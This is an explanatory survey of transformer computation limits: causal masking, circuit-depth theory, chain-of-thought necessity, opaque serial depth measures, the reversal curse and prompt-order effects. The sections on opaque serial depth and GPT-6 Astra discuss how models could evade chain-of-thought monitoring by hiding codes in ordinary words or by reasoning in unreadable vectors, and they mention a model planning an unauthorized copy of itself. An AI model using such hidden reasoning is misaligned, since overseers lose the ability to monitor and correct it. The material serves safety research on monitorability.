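ENTP predicts the next token without a causal mask. This requires extra computation, which changes what the model can calculate. With one layer and the same weights, masked and unmasked models make the same prediction because the last position can use every token in both. With two layers, their predictions can differ because removing the mask changes the earlier vectors that the last position uses. In the toy model, "like" ends at 3 with the mask and 4 without it.

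Ewer and colleagues prove that some masked models compute functions that no unmasked model can reproduce exactly. They also prove that some unmasked models compute functions that are impossible to reproduce exactly with a masked model that marks the first two positions differently. Both proofs allow any vector as input, while a real model has a fixed vocabulary. An unmasked model can still approximate any masked model by adding entries to its queries and keys that give later positions very low scores. The researchers argue that a masked model cannot always approximate an unmasked one.

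The argument uses a task called Count3. Given n numbers, the model counts the ordered pairs whose sum, together with the last number, is divisible by n. It then divides that count by n and gives the remainder as the next number. In one example, the last of 16 numbers is 49. The pair 41 and 38 counts because 41 + 38 + 49 = 128, which is divisible by 16. There are six such pairs, so the 17th number is 6. At the next step both the last number and the divisor change, which makes earlier work hard to reuse.

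In experiments with sequences of 64 numbers, small masked models and a prefix model failed to learn Count3, while unmasked models solved it almost perfectly. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B struggled even after fine-tuning and with the program for the task in the prompt. Ewer and colleagues prove only that a masked model of fixed width needs more layers as the sequence gets longer, and the proof depends on an unproven conjecture about the time and memory that Count3 requires. Their conclusion that no decoder-only model of any size can learn Count3 efficiently goes further than this proof. They also show that a decoder-only model could solve the task by writing out intermediate steps.

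On ordinary web text, the unmasked model reached a perplexity of 103.8, compared with 110.0 for the masked one. Both had six layers and worked with only 128 tokens at a time, so the result is weak evidence about large models. It does suggest that the mask reduces predictive accuracy somewhat, setting aside the computation each model needs.

### The base model as a simulator

If the next token depends only on the weights and the context, a base model's behaviour can change completely with the prompt. In September 2022 a writer called Janus argued that models like GPT therefore fit none of the categories AI safety researchers had mostly used, which Astral Codex Ten describes as agents that pursue a goal, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. Janus called such models simulators because they can continue a text as many characters would, without being any of them.

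Shanahan and colleagues develop the idea through role-play. They describe a base model as maintaining a "superposition" of characters, meaning a probability distribution over all the characters who fit the text so far. In symbols:

p(next token | context) = Σ p(writer | context) · p(next token | writer, context)

Suppose only cooks and railway fans write "I really like", and they do so equally often. Cooks continue with "chocolate" 60 percent of the time and "trains" 10 percent, and railway fans do the opposite. An ideal predictor gives both words a probability of 35 percent. If the software draws "trains", the writer is six times as likely to be a railway fan as a cook, and the later text will probably read like a railway fan's. This random choice becomes evidence about who is writing, because nothing in the context distinguishes it from a word that a person wrote.

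This explains why a base model can drift into a different role during a conversation, and why a user can push it into one. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a dialogue agent is "role-play all the way down", and that the simulator has no true voice or goals of its own.

The dependence structure cannot establish that conclusion. A network that computes a function of the text could use almost any internal process to do it, including one that pursues the same goal in every role. Low loss is evidence of how well a network predicts, but only studies of the network itself can show how it predicts. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the model explicitly represents its characters.

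A perfect predictor of text would need abilities that the writers it predicts do not have. For example, a web page might list the product of two large primes followed by the primes. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it. The word "simulator" can obscure this difference by making prediction sound like mere imitation.

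Shanahan and colleagues also limited their argument to base models, while the assistants most people use have gone through extensive post-training. The hangman results suggest that one part of the argument still applies after post-training. The tested models were all post-trained, and they still rarely committed to a secret when they had no access to their earlier reasoning.

### What reinforcement learning changes

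In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text, y, in response to a prompt, x, and training increases the expected reward:

J = Σ p(y | x) · R(y)

In reinforcement learning, an early token affects every later token and the final reward, so training can reward tokens for their effect on later text, which pretraining does not do. Reinforcement learning changes the weights and the objective, but the probability of an output y given a prompt x, p(y | x), is still a product of next-token probabilities, each computed only from the weights and the tokens so far.

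It can also make the simulator description less accurate. Developers often add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model's probabilities. The best possible result is then

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x) · e^(R(y)/β)

Suppose one reply has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and the base model gives the rewarded reply a probability of 10 percent. With β = 1, that probability rises to 23 percent, so the model still largely follows its predictions of human text. With β = 0.1, it rises to 99.96 percent, so the reward almost entirely determines the reply, and the probabilities no longer describe what a human writer would probably say.

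## How much computation fits between one token and the next

Training changes a model's weights but not its number of layers. Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, and it runs its context through all of them whether the next token is the word after "I really like" or the answer to a hard mathematics problem.

A longer prompt adds parallel computation but no more sequential steps. Each layer builds on the one below, and no connection runs from a higher layer to a lower one. In a 62-layer model, only the 12 layers above layer 50 can use a result computed there, whether at the same position or a later one. The result can reach layer 1 only if the model outputs it as a token, which then becomes input to the next forward pass.

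### What one pass cannot compute

Theorists describe this limit with circuits, which are networks of gates that each compute an operation such as AND or OR. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, so it measures how long a computation takes when any number of gates can work at the same time.

The main theorem covers transformers that have a fixed number of layers and store each number in about as many bits as it takes to write down a position in the text. A circuit of fixed depth can compute anything such a model computes in one pass. The circuit needs gates that take a majority vote, and its size grows no faster than some power of the input length. The class of problems these circuits can solve is called TC⁰.

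*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs, which cover models with and without a causal mask. An encoder like BERT therefore has the same limit as GPT.

TC⁰ is broad enough to include multiplying, dividing and sorting numbers, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) points out. The limit is tighter if the number of bits per value stays fixed as the text grows. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that such a model cannot tell whether a long enough string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

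*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists problems that probably lie outside TC⁰. They include simulating a machine that changes state with each input, deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way links, and solving systems of linear equations. As of August 2026, nobody had proved that these or any other problems a computer can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some power of the input length) lie outside TC⁰. Most statements about what a transformer cannot do in one pass assume that TC⁰ does not contain all such problems.

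### A row of shuffled cards

Suppose five cards lie in a row and a series of instructions reorders them. Each instruction lists, for places 1 to 5 in turn, the place the new card comes from. For example, 2 3 4 5 1 moves the card in place 2 to place 1, the card in place 3 to place 2, and so on, with the first card going to the end. The task is to give the final order.

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
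|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 1 3 4 5 | B A C D E |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | A C D E B |
| 1 2 4 3 5 | A C E D B |
| 5 4 3 2 1 | B D E C A |

A model that writes down the order after each instruction needs only a little computation per instruction, but one that has to answer immediately must combine all the instructions within its layers. It could merge the first two instructions into one shuffle while merging the third and fourth into another, and then merge the results. A thousand instructions would take ten rounds of merging, because 2¹⁰ is just over 1,000. The number of rounds grows slowly but without limit, so a network with a fixed number of layers eventually has too few. Li and colleagues prove that no method avoids this, assuming that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n.

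The limit could apply only to very long lists. If each round took three layers, a 60-layer model could run 20 rounds, enough for about a million instructions. The theorem therefore does not show that today's models must fail on lists of practical length. It also does not show whether training finds the method of pairs.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. The models could learn it well when they wrote out the steps. Without those steps, their accuracy was mostly around 20 percent, no better than picking a number from 1 to 5 at random.

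Examples with intermediate results also give a model more to learn from, which could have explained the improvement. To check, the researchers trained other models to predict the intermediate results at earlier positions without feeding those results back in. On the card task and two others that theorists believe are serial, models that wrote out the steps always did better, especially among models with few layers.

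The task is artificial, but keeping track of a changing state has practical uses. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* gives the examples of following characters in a story, analysing chess moves and working out what a program does.

### How written steps extend the limit

Li and colleagues show how a transformer can simulate any circuit, however deep, by writing tokens. Each token records the output of one gate. To compute the next gate, the model uses attention to fetch that gate's two inputs from the text, and the feed-forward network combines them. With T tokens, a shallow transformer can simulate a circuit of T gates.

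How much a model gains depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n. This table follows Merrill and Sabharwal:

| Written steps | What a model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Any task for a machine with a fixed number of states, including the card task, but nothing that takes much longer than n² steps on a standard theoretical computer |
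| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A short chain adds so little because a circuit can check every possible chain in parallel. Ten written yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 possible sequences, so for an input of 1,000 tokens, a circuit about a thousand times as large could check them all and keep the one in which each answer follows from those before it. A chain of 1,000 answers has far too many possible sequences for this.

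The content of the steps matters too. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues discuss, a model prompted to write a row of dots as long as a worked solution did no better than one that answered immediately. The dots carried no intermediate result back to the first layer.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Some also use unusual models. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions need modified normalization and a mask that also hides the current position. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length.

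Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) come closer to ordinary use in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. They prove that a fixed-depth model that answers immediately fails on long enough arithmetic expressions and systems of equations, unless its width grows faster than any power of the input length. The proof assumes that the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. If the model first writes out its steps in ordinary mathematical notation, five layers are enough for arithmetic expressions of any length, and four are enough for systems of equations.

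They also trained models on these two tasks and on two standard programming problems. Three-layer models that wrote out their steps were almost always right, while models with three to five layers that answered directly mostly scored below 60 percent. A three-layer model trained on expressions with up to 15 operators still did well on expressions with 16 to 18, so it had probably learned a procedure and not just memorized examples.

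### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) turns the theory into a number, opaque serial depth, that researchers can calculate for a particular model. The paper treats the model's whole computation as a circuit in which each gate combines at most two numbers, and marks the points that people can read, such as the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one readable point to the next, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that does the same computation. Without the size limit, a giant table of every possible input and answer would count as a shallow circuit.

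The first example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums.

| Part | Multiply | Add | Apply the activation function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
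| Whole network | | | | 9 |

For Gemma 3 27B they do the same for every operation. Of its 62 layers, 52 attend only to a limited stretch of recent text and take 185 steps each. The other ten attend to the whole context of T tokens and take 165 + 2 log₂ T steps each. Converting the input token to a vector and the last vector to scores takes another 52:

52 × 185 + 10 × (165 + 2 log₂ T) + 52 = 11,322 + 20 log₂ T

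At the full context length of 128,000 tokens, log₂ T rounds up to 17 and the total is 11,662 steps. Doubling the length adds only 20 steps. The total is an upper bound, since someone may find a shallower circuit. Each step is tiny, such as a single addition.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that does the calculation automatically, with results about 28 percent higher for the Gemma 3 models. It gave 4,096 steps for a mixture of experts that uses 11 billion parameters per token, compared with 11,268 for the similar-sized Gemma 3 12B. Part of that gap comes from the mixture of experts having 28 layers while Gemma has 48, but developers do tend to enlarge such models by adding experts that work side by side instead of adding layers.

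### Recurrence, vectors and unreadable memory

Other designs would let a model take many more steps between readable points. The table compares their growth rates, where L is the number of layers, D the number of entries in a vector, T the number of tokens and C the number of reasoning steps. The last column takes L and D from Gemma 3 27B and sets T to 128,000 and C to 1,000. It leaves out constant factors, so only the rough ratios are meaningful.

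| Design | Depth grows in proportion to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L × (log T + log D) | 1,860 |
| Recurrent layers | (L + T) × log D | 1.7 million |
| Reasoning in vectors | L × C × (log T + log D) | 1.9 million |
| Persistent memory that people cannot read | No limit set by L, T, C or D | – |

In a recurrent layer, each position's state depends on the state before it, so a path of computation can run through the entire text. Reasoning in vectors can make that path longer. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the model feeds its last vector back in as the next input instead of writing a token, so each reasoning step adds the depth of a whole forward pass. With a persistent unreadable memory, a model can also build on vectors it stored in earlier sessions, so the path can keep growing indefinitely.

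Vectors are attractive because a token holds so little information. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so one token carries at most 18 bits. The vector the model uses to predict that token has 5,376 entries, which take up 86,016 bits at 16 bits each.

The recurrent row overstates the depth of the layers in most current hybrid models. Linear attention's running summary is a sum over earlier tokens, which a circuit can compute by adding terms in pairs instead of one after another. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, note that Mamba and DeltaNet layers also have parallel forms, so they increase depth only moderately even if the software runs them one token at a time. Recurrent networks also have a disadvantage. Feng and colleagues prove that those of fixed size cannot solve their arithmetic and equation tasks using the written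 steps that work for a transformer.

### Redwood's alternative measure

Any such measure depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, propose a rule that a developer can apply before training a model. For a point in the model's computation to count as readable, pretraining must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images. Later training must not have added tokens or vectors that had no meaning in pretraining. Developers must not have changed the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its internal vectors.

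Under this rule, a model can summarize its context, keep written notes or exchange messages with other agents without increasing its depth, but reasoning with invented tokens does increase it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard designs that feed back a weighted blend of several possible tokens as readable, but Sheffield and colleagues do not.

They also treat reinforcement learning differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that enough of it could make a chain of thought unreadable, and then its tokens would no longer break up the path. In Redwood's measure, ordinary reinforcement learning never changes the depth, even if the text turns into gibberish. That makes the measure easier to apply but leaves out one of the main ways reasoning could become hard to follow.

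Redwood's gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so its figures are lower. It puts Gemma 3 1B at 1,954 steps, against 4,490 by DeepMind's method. For a standard transformer that attends to its whole context, the depth is roughly

L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. The number of layers matters most, because the other terms grow so slowly.

Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has risen slowly in open-weight models, and that none of those that reason in text is more than 17,000 steps deep. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token, so doubling it takes about 16 times as many parameters. They expect depth to double every three to four years if training computation keeps growing fivefold a year.

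Two recent models are deeper than this pattern predicts. Kimi-K3 uses DeltaNet-style layers, which the researchers consider somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a small normalization procedure many times in every layer, which adds about 12,200 steps. Each run handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could hold almost no hidden reasoning. Redwood calls the high score a flaw in its definition of depth.

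### Whether hard reasoning has to be written out

A 2025 position paper on monitoring AI systems argued that a transformer has to think out loud to do hard tasks, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out to make that argument precise. The theory supports it only for tasks that are hard because they need many steps in sequence. Gemma 3 27B performs about 54 billion operations per token, by the usual estimate of two per parameter, or about 4.6 million for every step on its longest path. A very large problem can therefore fit into one pass if it splits into separate parts.

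Sheffield and colleagues reply that the most worrying tasks are probably serial. A model could consider in parallel many ways to set up an unauthorized copy of itself, but it would then have to develop one plan and revise it. That is plausible, but nobody has proved how many steps such a plan takes, so nobody can tell whether 12,000 small operations are far too few.

Models can also do more reasoning without writing it down, even if their depth stays the same. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that base models with lower perplexity are better at this unwritten reasoning, and that some changes in architecture also improve it.

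When a task does need written steps, the text may leave most of them out. A model following the cards could write down every third order and compute the two in between within its layers. Even a complete list of orders shows the result of each step but not how the model reached it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a readable point is only a snapshot of the computation, although a chain of thought often includes the method too because it imitates human explanations.

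The text could also mean something other than what it appears to mean. Five cards have 120 possible orders, so a model could assign an ordinary English word to each order and track the cards in what looks like idle chatter. The theorems also apply to this code, since they require only that the tokens carry the information. Pretraining is the reason to expect plain language instead, because it teaches the model to use words as people do.

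One way to look for a hidden code is to reword the reasoning, which should destroy the code but preserve the ordinary meaning. Sheffield and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that current models can cope with some rewording after extra training. The test would not rule out a code that a model uses only rarely.

Reinforcement learning weakens a model's tendency to reason in plain language because it rewards the result, regardless of the words used to reach it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judged in March 2026 that pretraining still had the greater influence on chains of thought, but they warned that much more reinforcement learning could change this. The OpenAI study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what their written reasoning contains. The researchers expect models to become harder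 to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more capable.

### GPT-6 Astra and recurrent depth

At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, identifies the reported technique as "recurrent depth". A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token. Running all the layers k times multiplies the depth by k.

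Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Redwood's paper, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to report changes of this kind, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026).

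OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, but the cause is disputed. Sheffield and colleagues think extra depth may have contributed. They point out that OpenAI's previous models may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the model it replaced.

Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, questions the link between looping and hidden reasoning. According to a translation published by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, Raschka attributes Astra's shorter reasoning to better models making fewer mistakes and needing less scratch work. GPT-5.6 Luna used 80 percent more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar results, and nobody concluded that Sol was less transparent. Making fewer mistakes could explain why Astra writes less, but it does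 not show that what Astra writes is as informative as earlier models' reasoning.

Pachocki's figure, if correct, rules out long chains of reasoning in vectors, which would multiply the depth by hundreds or thousands. It still allows a few loops, since running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as running 120 layers once. Some smaller models, such as ByteDance's Ouro, are publicly known to loop their layers, and Google's DiffusionGemma passes vectors as well as text between its refinement steps. Public evidence suggests that the leading assistants use a modest amount of recurrence at most, and none is known to do its main reasoning in vectors.

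## Tests of order, direction and answer likelihood

Theory describes the limits on what a model can compute in one pass, but only tests can show what trained models do within them. Researchers have traced several odd test results to left-to-right prediction. Models recall some facts in only one direction, change their answers when parts of a prompt are reordered, and make more mistakes when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text. "Left-to-right prediction" can mean the causal mask, the next-token loss or the order in which people write things down, and a developer who wants to remove one of these effects has to know which to change.

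### Facts that models recall in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues showed that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that requires "B is A". They invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", so that they could control the order in which a model saw each fact. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 phrasings. These are the percentages of questions that the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly:

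| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

When the questions were reversed, so that the model was given a description and had to name the person, it assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the dataset. A Llama model and smaller versions of GPT-3 failed in the same way. The training data also included other facts in both orders, which could have taught the models that such statements are reversible, but this didn't help.

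The problem disappears when the fact is in the prompt. GPT-3 models of all sizes scored between 97 and 100 percent when given a statement in one order and asked for the reverse. They could make the inference from text in the prompt, but not from facts stored in their weights.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it answered correctly 79 percent of the time. They then asked it to name a child of each parent it had identified correctly, and it named the celebrity in 33 percent of cases, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. Comparing the two percentages understates the gap, because the second question left out the pairs GPT-4 had already got wrong. This is weaker evidence than the tests with invented facts, since the researchers did not know what text GPT-4 had trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold personal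 information. Llama base models, which had no such training, showed the same asymmetry.

### Why the loss matters more than the mask

When a model trains on "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time", the loss rewards it for predicting the title from the name. It also rewards predicting the name, but only from the text before the name. With A for the name and B for the title, training raises p(A) and p(B | A), while the reversed question needs

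p(A | B) = p(A) · p(B | A) / Σ p(A′) · p(B | A′), summed over all names A′

The model has the information in principle, but to use it, it would have to check the title against every name it knows. Training on this sentence does not reward a shortcut. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. In that model, training on forward facts fills one block of a weight matrix but leaves the block needed for reversed questions at zero.

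In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested the mask and the loss separately. They compared ordinary next-token training with BERT-style masked-token training, which has no causal mask. In a third method, they kept the causal mask but put a copy of each fact with a blank in it before the complete version, as in "(blank) directed A Journey Through Time. Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time." The model then had to predict the name after seeing the title. The table gives the percentage of reversed questions that each model answered correctly.

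| Facts | Next-token | Gapped copy, causal mask | Masked-token, no causal mask | Gaps never in the first name or term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial relations | near 0 | 99.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | near 0 | 16.7 | 60.2 | 0 |
| Fictional celebrities | near 0 | 45.0 | 86.4 | 0 |

A model with a causal mask could learn to reverse facts, and a model without one scored zero if training never required it to predict the first name or term. The reversal curse therefore comes from which words the loss trains a model to predict from which others. The gap between the two middle columns is less informative, because on the last two datasets the researchers compared a BERT model with 340 million parameters to a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion.

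Models could also fail at reversal because they don't know the inverse relation, such as "son" for "father". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented families. After reading that A is the father of B, a model might be asked "Who is the son of A?", which requires the inverse relation but keeps the names in their original order. With suitable training, the models answered more than 95 percent of such questions correctly. They did far worse when the names had to come in the opposite order, even for "friend", where the relation is the same in both directions.

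Changing the data can also fix the problem. Zhu and colleagues included facts about people's jobs in both orders, and the gap on those facts nearly vanished. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, automated this at Meta by training on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards. They kept names and similar phrases intact, so the sentence about Barrington becomes "A Journey Through Time directed Daphne Barrington". Models trained this way did far better on reversed questions than models trained only forwards with the same total computation.

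These remedies seem to teach the model a second fact instead of making the first reversible. In Coda-Forno and colleagues' successful models, the vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not find a consistent relationship between them. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) report a design that can reverse facts without using reversed data or removing the causal mask. It uses JEPA, a method that trains a network to predict internal representations instead of tokens.

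### The reversal curse in newer models

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and other Google researchers retested the effect on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked about each in both directions. For example, Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, and the reversed question is which band played its first gig there. The researchers counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in its original Wikipedia context.

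Without reasoning first, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 percent of forward questions about stored facts and 74 percent of reversed ones. Reasoning reduced the gap from about nine points to two. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were about as easy as forward ones for four of the 13 models tested and easier for the other nine.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that models associate the two parts of a fact in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one of them. The multiple-choice results don't establish this, because once "Oasis" appears among the options, a model can check the fact in the direction it learned. Reasoning could help in the same way, if the model lists several bands and checks each one.

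Newer models can still have the reversal curse despite the small gap. Well-known facts appear online in many phrasings, so a model has often seen both orders. A better test is to teach a model new facts in one order and ask for them in reverse, and Gemma 3 (2025) still scored near zero on this. For ordinary users, the effect now matters mainly for obscure facts, for company documents used in fine-tuning, and when the model answers without reasoning.

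### The order of premises

The reversal curse doesn't affect facts given in the prompt, but their order can still matter. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) gave models the same logical rules in different orders. In the hardest tests, accuracy was about a third when the rules came in the order the proof uses them, and close to zero when they were shuffled.

The mask offers one explanation. If "B implies C" comes before "A implies B", the model processes the first premise without information about the second and has to connect the two later. But premise order also affects how people reason. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reversed the premises of problems that tend to produce fallacies, and most models committed fewer fallacies, much as people do. Models could have learned this sensitivity to order from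 human writing, in which arguments usually follow a natural sequence.

Shuffling doesn't always reduce accuracy, which also counts against attributing every order effect to the causal mask. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that clause order still affected reasoning models, but shuffling improved accuracy on one type of problem. The original order had grouped related clauses in a way that made models more likely to settle on a wrong structure too early.

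The effect has become small in some newer tests. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about who stands in front of or behind whom. Shuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewording them as well lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and another 11.2 for GPT-5. The mask cannot explain that further drop, because rewording leaves each premise in the same place.

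Models are even less sensitive to the order of finished reasoning. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of completed chains of thought, and models still extracted the answer almost as well. Finding an answer in completed work is much easier than producing the work, so this result does not show that models can reason in any order.

### Passage, question and options

Swapping whole parts of a prompt can still change accuracy substantially. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 decoder-only models, with up to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions about short passages. The models averaged 69.3 percent when the passage came first and 54.5 percent when it came after the question and options, which was little better than with no passage at all.

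Ok and Lee tested several explanations:

- Models may simply have seen more prompts with the passage first. But base models had about the same gap as instruction-tuned ones, and five worked examples in the unfavourable order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points.
- A long passage might make a model forget the options. But models could repeat the options about equally well in both orders.
- If the mask is responsible, models that read the whole prompt in both directions should have little or no gap. The gap was 2.3 points for Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder, and 14.7 for the decoder-only models.

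BERT and other encoder-only models had no gap either, but their accuracy was already near chance, so it could not fall much. Repeating the options after the passage raised the accuracy of decoder-only models by 8.2 points.

The researchers also left the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it. Accuracy fell to 42.5 percent, which shows that models normally rely on this connection. That score is 12 points lower than with the passage last, where the causal mask blocks the same connection, so some of the fall probably came from disrupting the model in a way that never occurred in training.

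When the options come before the passage, the causal mask lets each position in the passage use the question and all the options. The model could therefore mark evidence for option B while processing the passage. Ok and Lee overlook this possibility when they argue that the model can compare the options with the passage only at the end, as it answers.

Whether the question or the passage comes first, the mask stops the earlier text from drawing on the later text, so the mask alone doesn't predict which order will work better. Ok and Lee tested ten models that wrote short answers in their own words and found that they did better with the passage before the question. When four irrelevant passages accompanied the right one, putting the passages first scored 15.1 points higher on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. The likely explanation is that the mask makes order matter by limiting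 what information is available at each point, and training determines which of that information a model learns to use.

The effect also appears in larger models. When Gemini 3 Flash answered directly, it scored 87.4 percent with the passage first and 75.5 percent with the passage last. With chain of thought, the gap shrank from 11.8 points to 2.0. The reasoning tokens come after the whole prompt and can draw on all of it, so the model can make the comparison it missed earlier.

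### Repeating the whole prompt

Repeating the prompt should also help, because the model can use everything in the first copy when it processes the second. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were instructed not to reason first.

Repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. At the threshold used, chance alone would produce about three or four significant improvements and as many significant declines. In one task, designed to show the effect, the model had to give the 25th name in a list of 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.3 percent to 97.3 percent when it received the list and the question twice. Gains on standard tests were smaller.

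Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gain from repetition did not come from having extra positions to compute with. Multiple-choice questions improved more when the options came before the question, as the mask explanation predicts. Repetition adds little delay for prompts of ordinary length, because a model reads all the tokens of a prompt in parallel.

*Asking Again and Again* (2024) found no benefit from repeating only the question. This fits the same explanation if the question already comes last, because the second copy follows the same passage as the first and cannot change how the model processed the first copy.

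When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repetition helped in five comparisons, hurt in one and made no significant difference in 22. They note that reasoning models often restate the request anyway, which gives them a second copy. The tests date from early 2025, but the Gemini 3 Flash results suggest that newer models can still have the underlying weakness when they answer without reasoning.

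### Why the start and end of a prompt matter most

Models often find information more easily at the start or end of a long context than in the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) argues that part of this bias exists before training.

An untrained model has not learned to weight some tokens more than others, so we assume that each position averages all the positions it can use equally. We can then calculate how much each word in "I really like dark chocolate" contributes to the vector for "chocolate" after two layers, with one token per word. In the last two rows, each layer averages its result with the vector it received, a simplified version of how transformer layers add to their input.

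| Design | I | really | like | dark | chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, average only | 46% | 26% | 16% | 9% | 4% |
| Causal mask, mixed with input | 21% | 16% | 14% | 12% | 36% |
| No mask, mixed with input | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 40% |

The causal mask gives more influence to the start, because "I" contributes to the vectors of all the later words, and "chocolate" draws on those vectors as well as on "I" directly. Carrying each vector forward gives more influence to the end. Together, these two effects produce the U shape in the middle row. Chowdhury derives the general version and finds that the influence of the middle shrinks very quickly as a model gets deeper.

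Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, also account for how a model encodes word positions, which affects the balance between early and recent words. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) notes that common position encodings make a word's influence decay with distance, which works against the causal mask's bias toward the start of the text.

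These calculations describe a model's tendency before training and do not measure its accuracy afterwards. Training can teach a model to find a sentence in the middle of a long document, and Chowdhury does not claim that the bias is impossible to overcome. Human writing could also contribute to the bias, since introductions and conclusions tend to contain the most important information.

### Attention sinks

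Many attention heads give most of their weight to the first token, even when it is only a comma or a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. They noticed the effect when they deleted the oldest entries from a key-value cache to save memory. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens were gone, and that keeping four of them solved the problem.

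Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so when no token is useful, the head still needs a sink, a token to put the weight on. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token has an unusually small value vector. A head that gives it 95 percent of the weight therefore adds very little to the result and is effectively switched off. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes this as an implicit gate.

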